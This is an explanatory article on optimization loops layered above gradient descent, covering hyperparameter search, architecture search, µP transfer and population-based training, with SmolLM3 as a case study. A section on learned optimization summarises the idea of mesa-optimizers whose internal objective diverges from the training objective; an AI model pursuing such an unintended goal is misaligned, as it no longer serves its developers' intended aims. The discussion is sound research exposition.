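# Optimization loops above gradient descent: hyperparameter search, population-based training, meta-learning and research iteration

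## Gradient descent and the loops around it

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It measures a network's errors on some data, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeats, often millions of times. Using it requires choosing the size of the adjustments, the number of layers and the data before training starts, and choosing which network to keep once several have been trained. When these choices depend on the results of earlier training, they form a second search around gradient descent.

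The inner loop is the learning process itself. An outer loop runs or observes inner loops and uses the results to change how learning happens or which learners are kept. Automated search over training settings is an outer loop. So are population-based training, which copies the better of many networks over the worse ones while all of them are still learning, and meta-learning, which uses learning to improve a learning procedure. Ordinary research is also an outer loop in a looser sense, since laboratories try methods and keep the ones that work. Outer loops can be nested inside other outer loops. Each loop in the nest is a level, identified by what it varies, what it scores, how often it acts and what it carries forward.

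These nested loops matter particularly to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each loop has its own score, and it is not obvious which of those scores the finished network reflects.

### Weights, losses and held-out data

A network is a large formula, and its adjustable numbers are its weights. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on some data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Moving each weight a little in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. In the notation of Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, one step on a piece of data xₜ is

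Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(Wₜ; xₜ)

where W stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, the size of the step.

The learning rate and the number of layers are hyperparameters, settings that come from outside the inner loop. A bad choice can waste the whole run. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built the small language model SmolLM3, includes a trial of four learning rates on a model with a billion weights. At 0.05 the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. At 0.0001 training was stable but slow. The two values in between, 0.0005 and 0.005, did about equally well.

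Low training loss is a poor guide for such choices, because a network can achieve it partly by memorizing its examples. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. Gradient descent uses only the training set. Practitioners choose among runs by comparing performance on the validation set, called the validation score. They use the test set only for a final estimate of performance, because picking the best of many runs on the validation set is itself a mild form of fitting. With enough candidates, some will do well on those particular examples by luck.

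### The two-level problem

Write λ for the hyperparameters and θ for the weights. The outer loop looks for the λ that minimizes

F(θ\*(λ)), where θ\*(λ) = the θ that minimizes L(θ, λ)

Here L is the training loss and F is the outer objective, typically the loss on validation data. Reading the formula from the inside out, one fixes some settings, trains until the weights are as good as those settings allow, and then scores the result on F.

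*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) illustrates this with ridge regression, which can be solved by hand when there is one weight. The model predicts y as θx, and the training loss is the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λθ² on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ\*(λ) = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose the training data have Σxy = 12 and Σx² = 10. The inner loop returns θ = 1.2 with no penalty and θ = 1.0 with λ = 2. If a slope of 1.0 fits the validation data best, the outer loop selects λ = 2. Choosing λ by training error would select λ = 0 instead, because the unpenalized fit always has the lowest training error. The validation error depends on λ only through the weights that training produces.

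*Far-HO* (2018), which presents a software package for these problems, applies the same template to meta-learning. The inner variables are the weights of models for individual tasks, and the outer variables are the parameters of the meta-learner. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds architecture search, the selection of training data and automated scientific discovery. In scientific discovery, the outer problem is to design an objective, and the inner problem is to search for candidates that meet it.

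For ridge regression, θ\*(λ) is one exact number. For a neural network, it is an idealization. Training stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the loss has reached a minimum. SmolLM3, for example, trained on 11 trillion tokens because that was roughly what 384 processors could process in a month. Many different sets of weights may also minimize the training loss equally well. The formula in *Far-HO* chooses the minimizer with the best outer score, but real training doesn't select weights that way. Its result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

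Lorraine (2023), in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of hyperparameters. Some, such as penalties and architectural choices, change which weights are locally optimal. Others, such as the learning rate, affect only which of those optima training reaches and how fast. Taken literally, the two-level formula does not account for the second kind. The learning rate does not appear in L, so an exact θ\*(λ) would not depend on it. Yet the learning rate can determine whether a run succeeds or fails, which shows how much the path of training matters in practice.

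An outer loop therefore scores the weights after some number of steps from a random start, often far fewer steps than the final run will take. Hugging Face compared learning rates for SmolLM3 on runs of 100 billion tokens, under one percent of the final run's length, but warned that the best rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

### One model, five levels

SmolLM3 is a good example because Hugging Face published a lot about the decisions behind it. The lowest loop is gradient descent, where each step used a batch of about 2.36 million tokens, so training on 11 trillion tokens took roughly 4.7 million steps.

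The tuning runs are one level up. With 3-billion-weight models, a learning rate of 0.0002 clearly beat 0.0001, and 0.0003 was slightly better still. The team chose 0.0002 because the higher rate carried more risk of instability over a long run. It found little difference in quality between batch sizes of 2 and 4 million tokens, so it picked the value that ran fastest. At the final batch size, a 100-billion-token trial takes about 42,000 gradient steps. This is the interval at this level, meaning the number of inner steps between one outer step and the next.

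The team chose the architecture through similar trials, many of them on a smaller model of about a billion weights. One trial concerned attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens through many parallel "heads". In the original design, each head keeps its own stored record of the text so far, which takes up memory when people use the model. Quality barely fell when two, four or eight heads shared a record, but it suffered when sixteen or more did. In SmolLM3, four heads share each record. The team added each change that passed its trial to the baseline for testing the next one.

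The laboratory's choice of method changes more slowly. SmolLM3, the third generation of its family, kept the learning-rate schedule that had worked for SmolLM2. The team also decided against a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token, partly because the whole network would still have to fit in a phone's memory and partly because the company's training software did not yet support the design. A laboratory evidently considers deadlines and existing code when it scores a method.

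The loop above the laboratory is the field as a whole, in which laboratories reuse each other's designs. Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Nearly every laboratory in Hugging Face's survey of published recipes still used AdamW, which refines the basic gradient step by adapting the step size for each weight. Only Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 used a newer method, called Muon. Three generations of Llama and three of DeepSeek even kept the same internal settings for AdamW.

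| Level | What varies | What it scores | Rough number of steps | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 3 billion weights | Next-token loss on one batch | 4.7 million | The weights |
| Tuning runs | Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | Loss and benchmark results after a short run, stability, speed | A handful per setting | The chosen values |
| Choice of architecture | Attention design, number of layers, handling of word order | Loss, benchmark results, memory and speed in use | One or a few trials per proposed change; over 100 trials in the project, including tuning and data | The revised baseline |
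| Laboratory's choice of method | Whole recipes, datasets, training software | Quality of finished models, fit with goals and deadlines | Three model generations | Code, data, recipes, staff experience |
| Field's adoption | The methods that laboratories start from | Published results, reliability at scale, ease of use | A few lasting changes since 2017, out of thousands of experiments | Shared baselines, papers, open code |

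The table simplifies actual practice. A comparison of optimizers could belong in the second row or the fourth, and the second and third rows are not strictly nested. Strict nesting would require retuning the learning rate for every candidate architecture, but Hugging Face tested one change at a time and held everything else constant.

### Optimizers above and below

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary alignment researchers use for stacked optimization loops. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything; the person who designed it is the optimizer.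 Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. It is usually the base optimizer, and the objective it scores weights on is the base objective.

A meta-optimizer sits one layer above the base optimizer, and its task is to produce a good one. A mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") sits one layer below the base optimizer. It is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective, called the mesa-objective.

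People build a meta-optimizer on purpose and specify its objective, whereas training can produce a mesa-optimizer unintentionally, if a model that searches happens to do well on the training task. In that case, no programmer has specified the mesa-optimizer's objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards the agent for reaching a door, but an agent that sought anything red would earn the same reward. The two objectives lead to different behavior only when a maze has blue doors.

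The designed and the accidental case sometimes overlap. In the last of a series of posts based on the paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a network across varied environments so that it would adapt to new ones without retraining, and then argued that it had acquired a learning procedure of its own. The researchers wanted this inner learner but relied on training to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a chain of AI services that develop further services, in which one service could be a meta-optimizer relative to the service it develops and a mesa-optimizer relative to the service that developed it.

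Under their strict definition, the processes in the upper rows of the table may not count as optimizers. A tuning script compares candidates by an explicit score, but a research field has no single written objective, so it arguably optimizes nothing in this sense, however strongly it filters methods. The looser term "outer loop" covers both.

### A level is a position

Gradient descent sits at the bottom of the table only because the table starts there. Behrouz and colleagues order the parts of a learning system by how often they update, and they describe gradient descent at every level. One of their examples is linear attention, a cheaper relative of the attention in SmolLM3. The model keeps a matrix M as a memory of the text so far, and each new token changes it by the rule

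Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where the model computes the vectors k (a key) and v (a value) from the token. This is exactly one gradient step, with learning rate 1, on the loss −⟨Mkₜ, vₜ⟩, which falls as the memory responds to the key kₜ with more of the value vₜ. Seen this way, reading a text is the inner loop. Ordinary training, which adjusts the weights that produce k and v, has become the outer one.

The algebra is not in dispute, but it supports less than it might seem to. Designers wrote that update rule into the architecture, and its "loss" is the analyst's description, so the algebra is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer. It does mean that one can't say how much gradient descent contributes without specifying the level. Some forms of meta-learning deliberately use gradient descent as the outer loop.

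### Loops that pass on settings and loops that pass on weights

Lorraine describes the standard tuning loop. Each round starts from fresh weights, proposes settings based on the results so far, trains the model, and records the settings and final weights. After the last round, the loop returns the pair with the best validation loss, perhaps after retraining on all the data.

The effect of a search depends on whether the practitioner keeps only the winning settings or also the winning weights. The learning-rate trials for SmolLM3 supplied one number for the main run, and their weights were not used again. A loop of this sort can affect the finished network only through the training that follows. Keeping the winning weights also preserves whatever traits they contain, including those that no setting describes. If the runs differed only in their random starting points, the weights would be the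 only thing selected. Population-based training makes such selections repeatedly by copying weights in the middle of a run. People also do this, less systematically. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens, discarding the weights produced by about 420,000 gradient steps.

### Contribution and conflict

Computing time is a crude measure of how much each level contributes to the finished network. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 processor-hours, the trials 115,200, and the restart and debugging another 46,080. These figures don't measure how much each level improved the result. One bad learning rate can make millions of gradient steps worthless, but even a good one can't produce a language model without those steps. A fairer comparison needs a common unit, such as bits of optimization, which measure how rare an equally good result would be under random choice.

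The other question is whether a goal pursued at one level reaches the levels below, shapes what they learn, or conflicts with their own scores. Goals at different levels can conflict. For example, Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on general web pages because the next word is easier to predict, but the model is not necessarily more capable. An outer loop that compared datasets by the inner loop's loss could therefore choose the wrong one. An outer goal can also take effect without being part of the inner loop's loss. The memory that attention uses on a phone counted heavily in the choice of architecture, and the finished model uses less memory because gradient descent cannot change that architecture.

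## Searching over hyperparameters and architectures

The simplest outer loops leave gradient descent unchanged and only choose its settings. They differ in how they pick settings to try and how much training they give each trial.

### Grids, random draws and fitted models

Grid search fixes a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters require 16,384 runs, many of them nearly redundant. For example, if only the learning rate matters, a three-by-three grid over the learning rate and another hyperparameter tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while random search would test nine.

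Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tuned seven hyperparameters of small image classifiers on eight datasets and found that only one to four had much effect on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied by dataset, so nobody could have chosen the right grid in advance. Random search with eight trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

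It is also easy to work out how many random trials are enough. Suppose the aim is to include at least one setting from the best 5% of the search space. Each draw misses that region with probability 0.95, so the chance that T independent draws include a hit is

1 − 0.95ᵀ

At T = 59 the probability is about 95.2%, and at 58 it is just under 95%. The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula. Reaching the best 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 draws.

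The guarantee applies only to the ranges that somebody chose to sample from. If those ranges leave out every good learning rate, even the best 5% of settings will be bad. Validation scores are also noisy, so a search can try a good setting and fail to select it.

Neither grid search nor random search uses the results of earlier runs, so the fiftieth trial would be the same whatever the first 49 had shown. People who tune by hand do use those results, and sometimes it helps. Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with an expert's mixture of manual and grid search, on networks with 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

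Bayesian optimization automates this kind of learning. After each run, it refits a statistical model that predicts the validation scores of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a setting with a high predicted score, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough to be worth checking. The loop therefore keeps a model of the outer objective as well as a list of results. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites several comparisons in which Bayesian methods beat random search, but also evidence that the standard versions do no better than random search when there are many hyperparameters.

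### Stopping weak runs early

Stopping bad runs early also saves computing time. Successive halving starts many random settings, trains each one briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. In one example from Li and colleagues, 81 settings each get one pass over the training data. The best 27 then get three passes in total, the best nine get nine, the best three get 27, and the best one gets 81. Even if every stage restarts from scratch, this takes 405 passes, the equivalent of five full runs. Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561.

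This saves time only if early scores predict late ones, and nobody knows beforehand how well they will. Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, therefore runs several versions of the tournament. In the example, the most aggressive version starts with 81 settings, and the most cautious trains five settings to the end, which is ordinary random search. On image-classification tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, but on a dataset of house numbers, a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule did better than Hyperband.

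Hyperband uses results from the current settings to decide which to drop, but not to propose new ones. *DEHB* (2021) gives this as the reason Hyperband can fall behind Bayesian optimization in longer searches, and combines Hyperband's schedule with an evolutionary method that builds new settings from earlier ones that performed well. In both methods, a surviving run keeps its own settings and weights, whereas population-based training copies them between runs.

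Early stopping also changes the outer objective, because the loop now favors settings that do well early, which may not be the ones that do well eventually. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) trained four candidate image classifiers from scratch, first for 100 passes over the data and then for 600. The candidate with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600, and the one that did best after 600 had ranked third after 100.

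### The gradient of a learning rate

All these searches treat a training run as a box that returns a score. For some settings it is possible to look inside the box and compute which direction would have been better. Take one step of gradient descent, from weights w₀ to weights w₁:

w₁ = w₀ − η g₀, where g₀ = ∇L(w₀)

The old weights and their gradient g₀ do not depend on the learning rate η, so the derivative of w₁ with respect to η is −g₀. Writing g₁ for the gradient at the new weights, the chain rule gives

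dL(w₁)/dη = g₁ · (−g₀) = −g₁ · g₀

This quantity is called a hypergradient. When two successive gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a larger step would have lowered the loss further. When they point in opposite directions, the step was too large.

For example, suppose the loss is L(w) = w² and the weight starts at w = 1, where the gradient is 2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.8, where the gradient is 1.6, so the hypergradient is −3.2 and the rate should rise. A learning rate of 0.8 moves the weight past the minimum to −0.6, where the gradient is −1.2, so the hypergradient is +2.4 and the rate should fall. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight exactly to the minimum, and the hypergradient is zero.

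The learning rate can then take gradient steps of its own during training:

η ← η + κ g₁ · g₀

The rule adds very little computation, because ordinary training already computes both gradients. But it introduces a new hyperparameter, κ, the step size for changing the step size.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, respond by tuning κ in the same way. They extend the software that automatically computes gradients for the weights so that it also computes them for η, κ and as many further levels as the user wants. Each level adjusts the step size of the level below, and only the top step size stays fixed.

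This is useful only if the topmost step size needs less careful tuning than the original learning rate did. Chandra and colleagues tested that on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, giving every level in the stack the same starting step size. Each added level reduced sensitivity to this value by roughly a factor of ten, until the results converged at five or six levels. Stacks recovered from starting values that were far too small, because successive gradients point in similar directions when steps are tiny, which raises the learning rate. But every stack did badly when the value was above 100, because huge steps make the loss too erratic to provide a useful signal.

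The 2022 version of the paper, by Chandra, Xie and colleagues, includes larger tests. One adapted a pretrained image network with 152 layers to a new dataset. With a fixed learning rate of 0.000001, the network ended with an error of 91.5%. Starting from the same rate, one level of tuning reduced the error to 11%. A second level also made significant progress from a starting rate of 0.01. Each level added only 1–2% to the running time. On a small language model, tuning compensated for bad learning rates but didn't improve on a good one. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 5.27 with an expert's fixed rate and 5.41 with tuning.

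Some human tuning was still necessary. In the larger networks, training diverged if the upper levels started with step sizes that were too large, so Chandra and colleagues used much smaller starting values for those levels when the bottom learning rate was high than when it was low. A user who does not know whether the learning rate is high or low would not know which values to use.

These stacks differ from the other outer loops in this section because every level has the same objective, a lower training loss on the next step. This removes one possible source of conflict between levels, but it also limits which settings the stack can select. In the ridge regression example, minimizing training loss would remove the penalty. Optimizing one step ahead can also favor settings that help immediately over settings that help by the end of training. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work that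 found this "short-horizon bias" in a related method. The stack also cannot produce a new update rule, which learned optimizers attempt to do.

### Searching for an architecture

Neural architecture search applies an outer loop to the structure of the network. Zoph and Le made the idea famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their method, a second network called the controller writes out an architecture one choice at a time, such as the size of a filter or the connections between layers. The search trains the resulting "child" network and measures its validation accuracy R. The controller's weights φ then take a step of the form

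φ ← φ + η R ∇ log P(architecture; φ)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the architecture it wrote. The gradient raises that probability, and R scales the increase, so the controller gradually comes to prefer the choices that led to accurate children. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

Gradient descent trains both the child's weights and the controller's, but no gradient passes between them. The controller receives one score for each child, and the search then discards the child's weights. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), measured that score on 5,000 images held back from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

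Learning from so little information per child network took a lot of compute. The original search used 800 processors for two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). Its best network had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, competitive with the best human designs of the time. The controller was responsible for only part of that accuracy. A version of the same 39-layer design with fewer filters, and about a fifth as many weights, had an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le also ran a small grid search over the learning rate and other settings after the architecture search.

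*DARTS* (2018), short for differentiable architecture search, replaces the controller with a gradient. Rather than choosing one operation for each connection in the network, it computes all the candidates and mixes their outputs:

mixed output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

Each candidate operation o has a score αₒ, and the formula turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Small changes in the scores now produce small changes in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. They are trained to minimize validation loss, while the weights are trained to minimize training loss. This is the two-level problem from the previous section with α in place of λ.

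Solving that problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every change to α. DARTS instead alternates between updating α and updating the weights and, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains, approximates the fully trained weights with a single gradient step. At the end, it keeps the highest-scoring operation on each connection, and the researcher trains the resulting network from scratch. A search takes a few processor-days.

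The final network therefore differs from the one that the outer loop evaluated. If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they make up about 67%, 24% and 9% of the mixture. Keeping only the first discards a third of the mixture that achieved the good validation loss. DARTS also searched for image classifiers using a stack of eight cells, the repeated building blocks whose internal structure it designs, and then built the final network from 20.

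### How much the search contributed

Li and Talwalkar tested whether these methods beat a well-run random search, which earlier papers had barely checked. Those papers had compared one leading method with a single random architecture, and DARTS with eight random architectures on one benchmark and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar used the same search spaces as DARTS and roughly the same computing budget.

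Their better version of random search shares weights among candidates, the one idea it borrows from the specialized methods. It keeps one large set of weights that covers every possible operation, and it always picks architectures at random, without learning which to propose. For each batch of data, it picks one architecture and trains only the weights that architecture uses. Afterwards it scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and retrains the best from scratch.

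| Search method | CIFAR-10 error, average over repeated trainings | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |

On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Li and Talwalkar tried several configurations of their own method before settling on one, and their image network had 4.3 million weights to DARTS's 3.3 million. Results also varied from run to run. A second search on Penn Treebank ended at a perplexity of 56.5, one point worse than the first, which is a larger difference than the one between random search and DARTS. A language model designed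 by hand had already reached 54.4.

Random choice probably works this well because most of the available choices are good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested this in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* by training 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, an architecture on the edge of the top 5% is less than half a point better than the average one. Fifty-nine random draws would very probably find an architecture that good, but the gain would hardly justify the effort.

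Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with the average random architecture from each method's own space, using identical training for both. The largest gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, and some methods did worse than the random average. Changes to the training recipe, such as training for longer and on artificially altered images, raised accuracy by more than three points. Replacing the set of available operations with a deliberately inferior one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that much of the performance came from the hand-designed arrangement of the cells. Retraining the same architectures with a different random seed also changed their ranking considerably.

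Much of the apparent success of architecture search therefore came from the people who designed the search space and the training recipe. Their research, one level above the automated search, had already removed most of the bad options. Still, two of the eight methods each beat the average random architecture by 2% or more, in relative terms, on one of the other datasets, and the study left out the most compute-intensive searches, including Zoph and Le's, so it does not show that search is useless. A wider space would also contain more bad architectures, leaving more for a search to do. Code-writing agents that can rewrite a whole training recipe search a space of this kind.

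### Tuning a model that can only be trained once

A laboratory with enough compute for only one full training run cannot do fifty-nine full runs to tune its settings. It has to tune on runs that need less compute and then use the resulting settings in the full run. SmolLM3's developers used shorter runs of the full-size model. More often, even a short run at full size takes too much compute, so the trials use a smaller model, called a proxy model.

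*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes two ways to choose settings for the target model using results from smaller proxy models. The first is to fit a scaling law, a formula for how the best setting changes with model size. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 10 million weights, 0.002 at 40 million and 0.001 at 160 million. The rate halves whenever the model grows fourfold, so extending the trend to 2.56 billion weights gives 0.00025, though the trend may not hold at that size.

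The second way is to scale the network so that the best setting doesn't change with its size. The usual method is maximal update parameterization, or µP, and using it to carry settings from a small proxy to a larger network is called µTransfer. It concerns width, the number of units in each layer. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In a unit that adds up n inputs, these changes tend to align with the inputs, so they shift the unit's output by an amount proportional to n. In a network twice as wide, the same learning rate has twice the effect, so a rate that was ideal for the proxy is too high.

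µP cancels this growth. If the target is m times as wide as the proxy, the learning rate for its hidden layers is the proxy's rate divided by m. The random starting weights in those layers shrink by √m, and the input to the final layer shrinks by m. Going from a width of 128 to 1,024 makes m equal to 8. The user still searches over one learning rate, on the small model, and the formulas convert it. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), the method's developers showed that this worked at the scale of GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020.

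The proxies can be very small. For *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), researchers chose the learning rate on a model with half a million weights, then checked that it was still the best at larger widths. The experiments in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) start from a width of 48 and also increase the batch size with the square root of the width. The method also works for mixture-of-experts models, though *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that the best learning rate drifts slightly upward as width increases.

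A final run differs from a trial in length as well as width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirms that µP carries the peak learning rate across widths, but finds that longer runs need lower peaks. It corrects for this by dividing the rate by the cube root of the increase in length, so a run eight times as long would use half the rate. A laboratory that tuned on short runs and relied on µP alone would set the rate too high for a long one.

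Changing a model's depth can also prevent settings from transferring. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned on a small image model transferred well to wider models of the same depth but not to a much deeper one. The deeper model fitted even its training data poorly, and its test accuracy stalled midway through training until the learning rate came down, a sign that the steps had been too large. µP's theory covers only width, although other researchers have proposed extensions to depth. µP's developers also warned that settings may not transfer to a different dataset.

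How well learning rates transfer across widths also depends on the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tests newer optimizers that rescale whole matrices of gradients. µP transferred learning rates better than the standard setup, but the best rate still changed with width for Shampoo and SOAP. This is apparently because the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and real networks are not wide enough for it to apply closely to these optimizers. Splitting the matrices into fixed-size blocks solved the problem.

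Researchers also disagree about why µTransfer works when it does. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. They attribute transfer after that point to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. On their account, µP mostly acts like a warmup, a period of small steps at the beginning, and a modified warmup schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research that places µTransfer's effect mainly in early training. A team that copies the µP formulas but handles weight decay differently may therefore not get the transfer it expects.

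Small trials can mislead about methods as well as settings. The conference tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) cites a comparison in which newer optimizers sped up training less than their inventors had claimed, and the speedup shrank as models grew. An outer loop that compared these optimizers only on small models would overestimate the speedup at full size.

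## Population-based training: selection that acts on weights during a run

Most searches in the previous section discard a trial's weights after scoring it. Population-based training (PBT) keeps the weights and periodically copies the better networks over the worse ones during the run. Gradient descent and the outer loop therefore both change the weights, each according to its own score.

### One round with 20 learners

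Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, gave each network its own hyperparameters as well as its own weights. In the simplest version, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Every network trains by gradient descent for a fixed interval.
2. The algorithm scores every network on the outer objective, such as validation accuracy.
3. Each network in the bottom 20% receives the weights and hyperparameters of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
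4. The algorithm multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training resumes.

Suppose 20 image classifiers have trained for 5,000 steps, and the only hyperparameter under search is the learning rate. The best four have validation accuracies of 81%, 80%, 79% and 78%, and the worst four have 52%, 50%, 44% and 31%. For the worst network, the algorithm picks one of the top four at random, say the one at 80%, whose learning rate is 0.002. It copies that network's weights into the worst network and changes the worst network's learning rate from 0.01 to either 0.0016 or 0.0024. It does the same for the other three in the bottom group, with a separate random draw for each, and leaves the remaining 16 alone. After another 5,000 steps, the copy and the original have different weights, because they trained with different learning rates and on the data in a different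 order. The algorithm then compares their accuracies when it ranks the networks again.

No network starts again from scratch, so the search takes about as long as one training run, though on 20 times the hardware. Settings can also change a lot in that time. Multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 ten times reduces it to about a tenth of its starting value, and a run can include far more than ten rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models for 400,000 steps, with each model due for comparison every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times.

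Other versions change the copying rule. In one, each network is compared with another chosen at random and copies it only if the other's recent scores are better by a statistically significant margin. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models PBT mathematically as continuous training interrupted by occasional jumps. In its version, the chance of copying a network is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a network that scores one unit higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

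### What copying adds

Unlike ordinary tuning, PBT acts many times within a run, so it produces a schedule for each setting instead of one fixed value. It can also combine progress that different networks made under different settings.

A small example from Jaderberg and colleagues shows how. The goal is to maximize

Q = 1.2 − θ₀² − θ₁²

but gradient descent can only use a substitute, 1.2 − h₀θ₀² − h₁θ₁², where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Two learners start with both weights at 0.9. The first has h = (1, 0), so it shrinks θ₀ and never touches θ₁. The second has h = (0, 1) and does the reverse. Left alone, each can reach at most 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, and a search that picked the better of the two would return 0.39. Under PBT, the weaker learner copies the other's weights every four steps and then continues in its own, slightly altered direction. Progress on both weights ends up in the same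 network, which reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from altering the settings.

In this example, the outer objective also differs from the loss. PBT needs only the value of Q, not its gradient. For the translation models, the outer objective was BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient descent usually can't optimize directly. PBT reached a test-set BLEU of 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a baseline with heavily tuned settings.

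Most of the other experiments used reinforcement learning, and their baseline was random search with the same number of learners. On 15 tasks in a 3D maze environment, PBT raised the average score of the best agent from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games the score rose from 147% to 181%, but on six small StarCraft II tasks it rose only from 36% to 39%. Populations of ten or fewer learners gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

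Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying weights and copying hyperparameters separately, on four of the maze tasks with 20 agents. Copying only weights beat random search on two tasks, and copying only hyperparameters beat it on one. Copying both beat it on all four. Training with the hyperparameters fixed at the values PBT had reached by the end did worse than full PBT, so part of the benefit came from changing them during training.

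In the runs for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees, every final network descended from a single initial network. Copying makes this likely because it can end an initial network's line but can't start a new one. If one network learns a good strategy by luck, copying can therefore spread that strategy to the whole population, along with any other traits in the network's weights.

### Separating selection from tuning in language models

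Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied population-based training to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a puzzle is correct. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-weight model and compared them with eight separate runs that used the same amount of computing. Because validation scores are noisy in this setting, their rule is cautious and changes only copies in the bottom quarter. Within that group, copies that trail the best by a moderate margin get altered hyperparameters, and only those that trail by a large margin get another copy's weights.

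They ran the comparison on a set of logic puzzles, starting once from a carefully tuned configuration and once from a plausible but poor one whose learning rate was too high. They also ran a version that copies learners but never changes their settings. "Best learner" below means the one with the highest validation score.

| Method | Tuned start, average of eight | Tuned start, best learner | Poor start, average of eight | Poor start, best learner |
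|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

From the poor start, the separate runs improved at first and then deteriorated. Selection alone prevented most of the damage because a collapsing learner could resume from a healthy one, and changing the settings recovered most of the remaining loss. From the tuned start, PBT mainly helped the weaker learners. A developer who keeps only the best of eight models would have gained 0.1 points, although Xu and colleagues found larger average gains on three other benchmarks.

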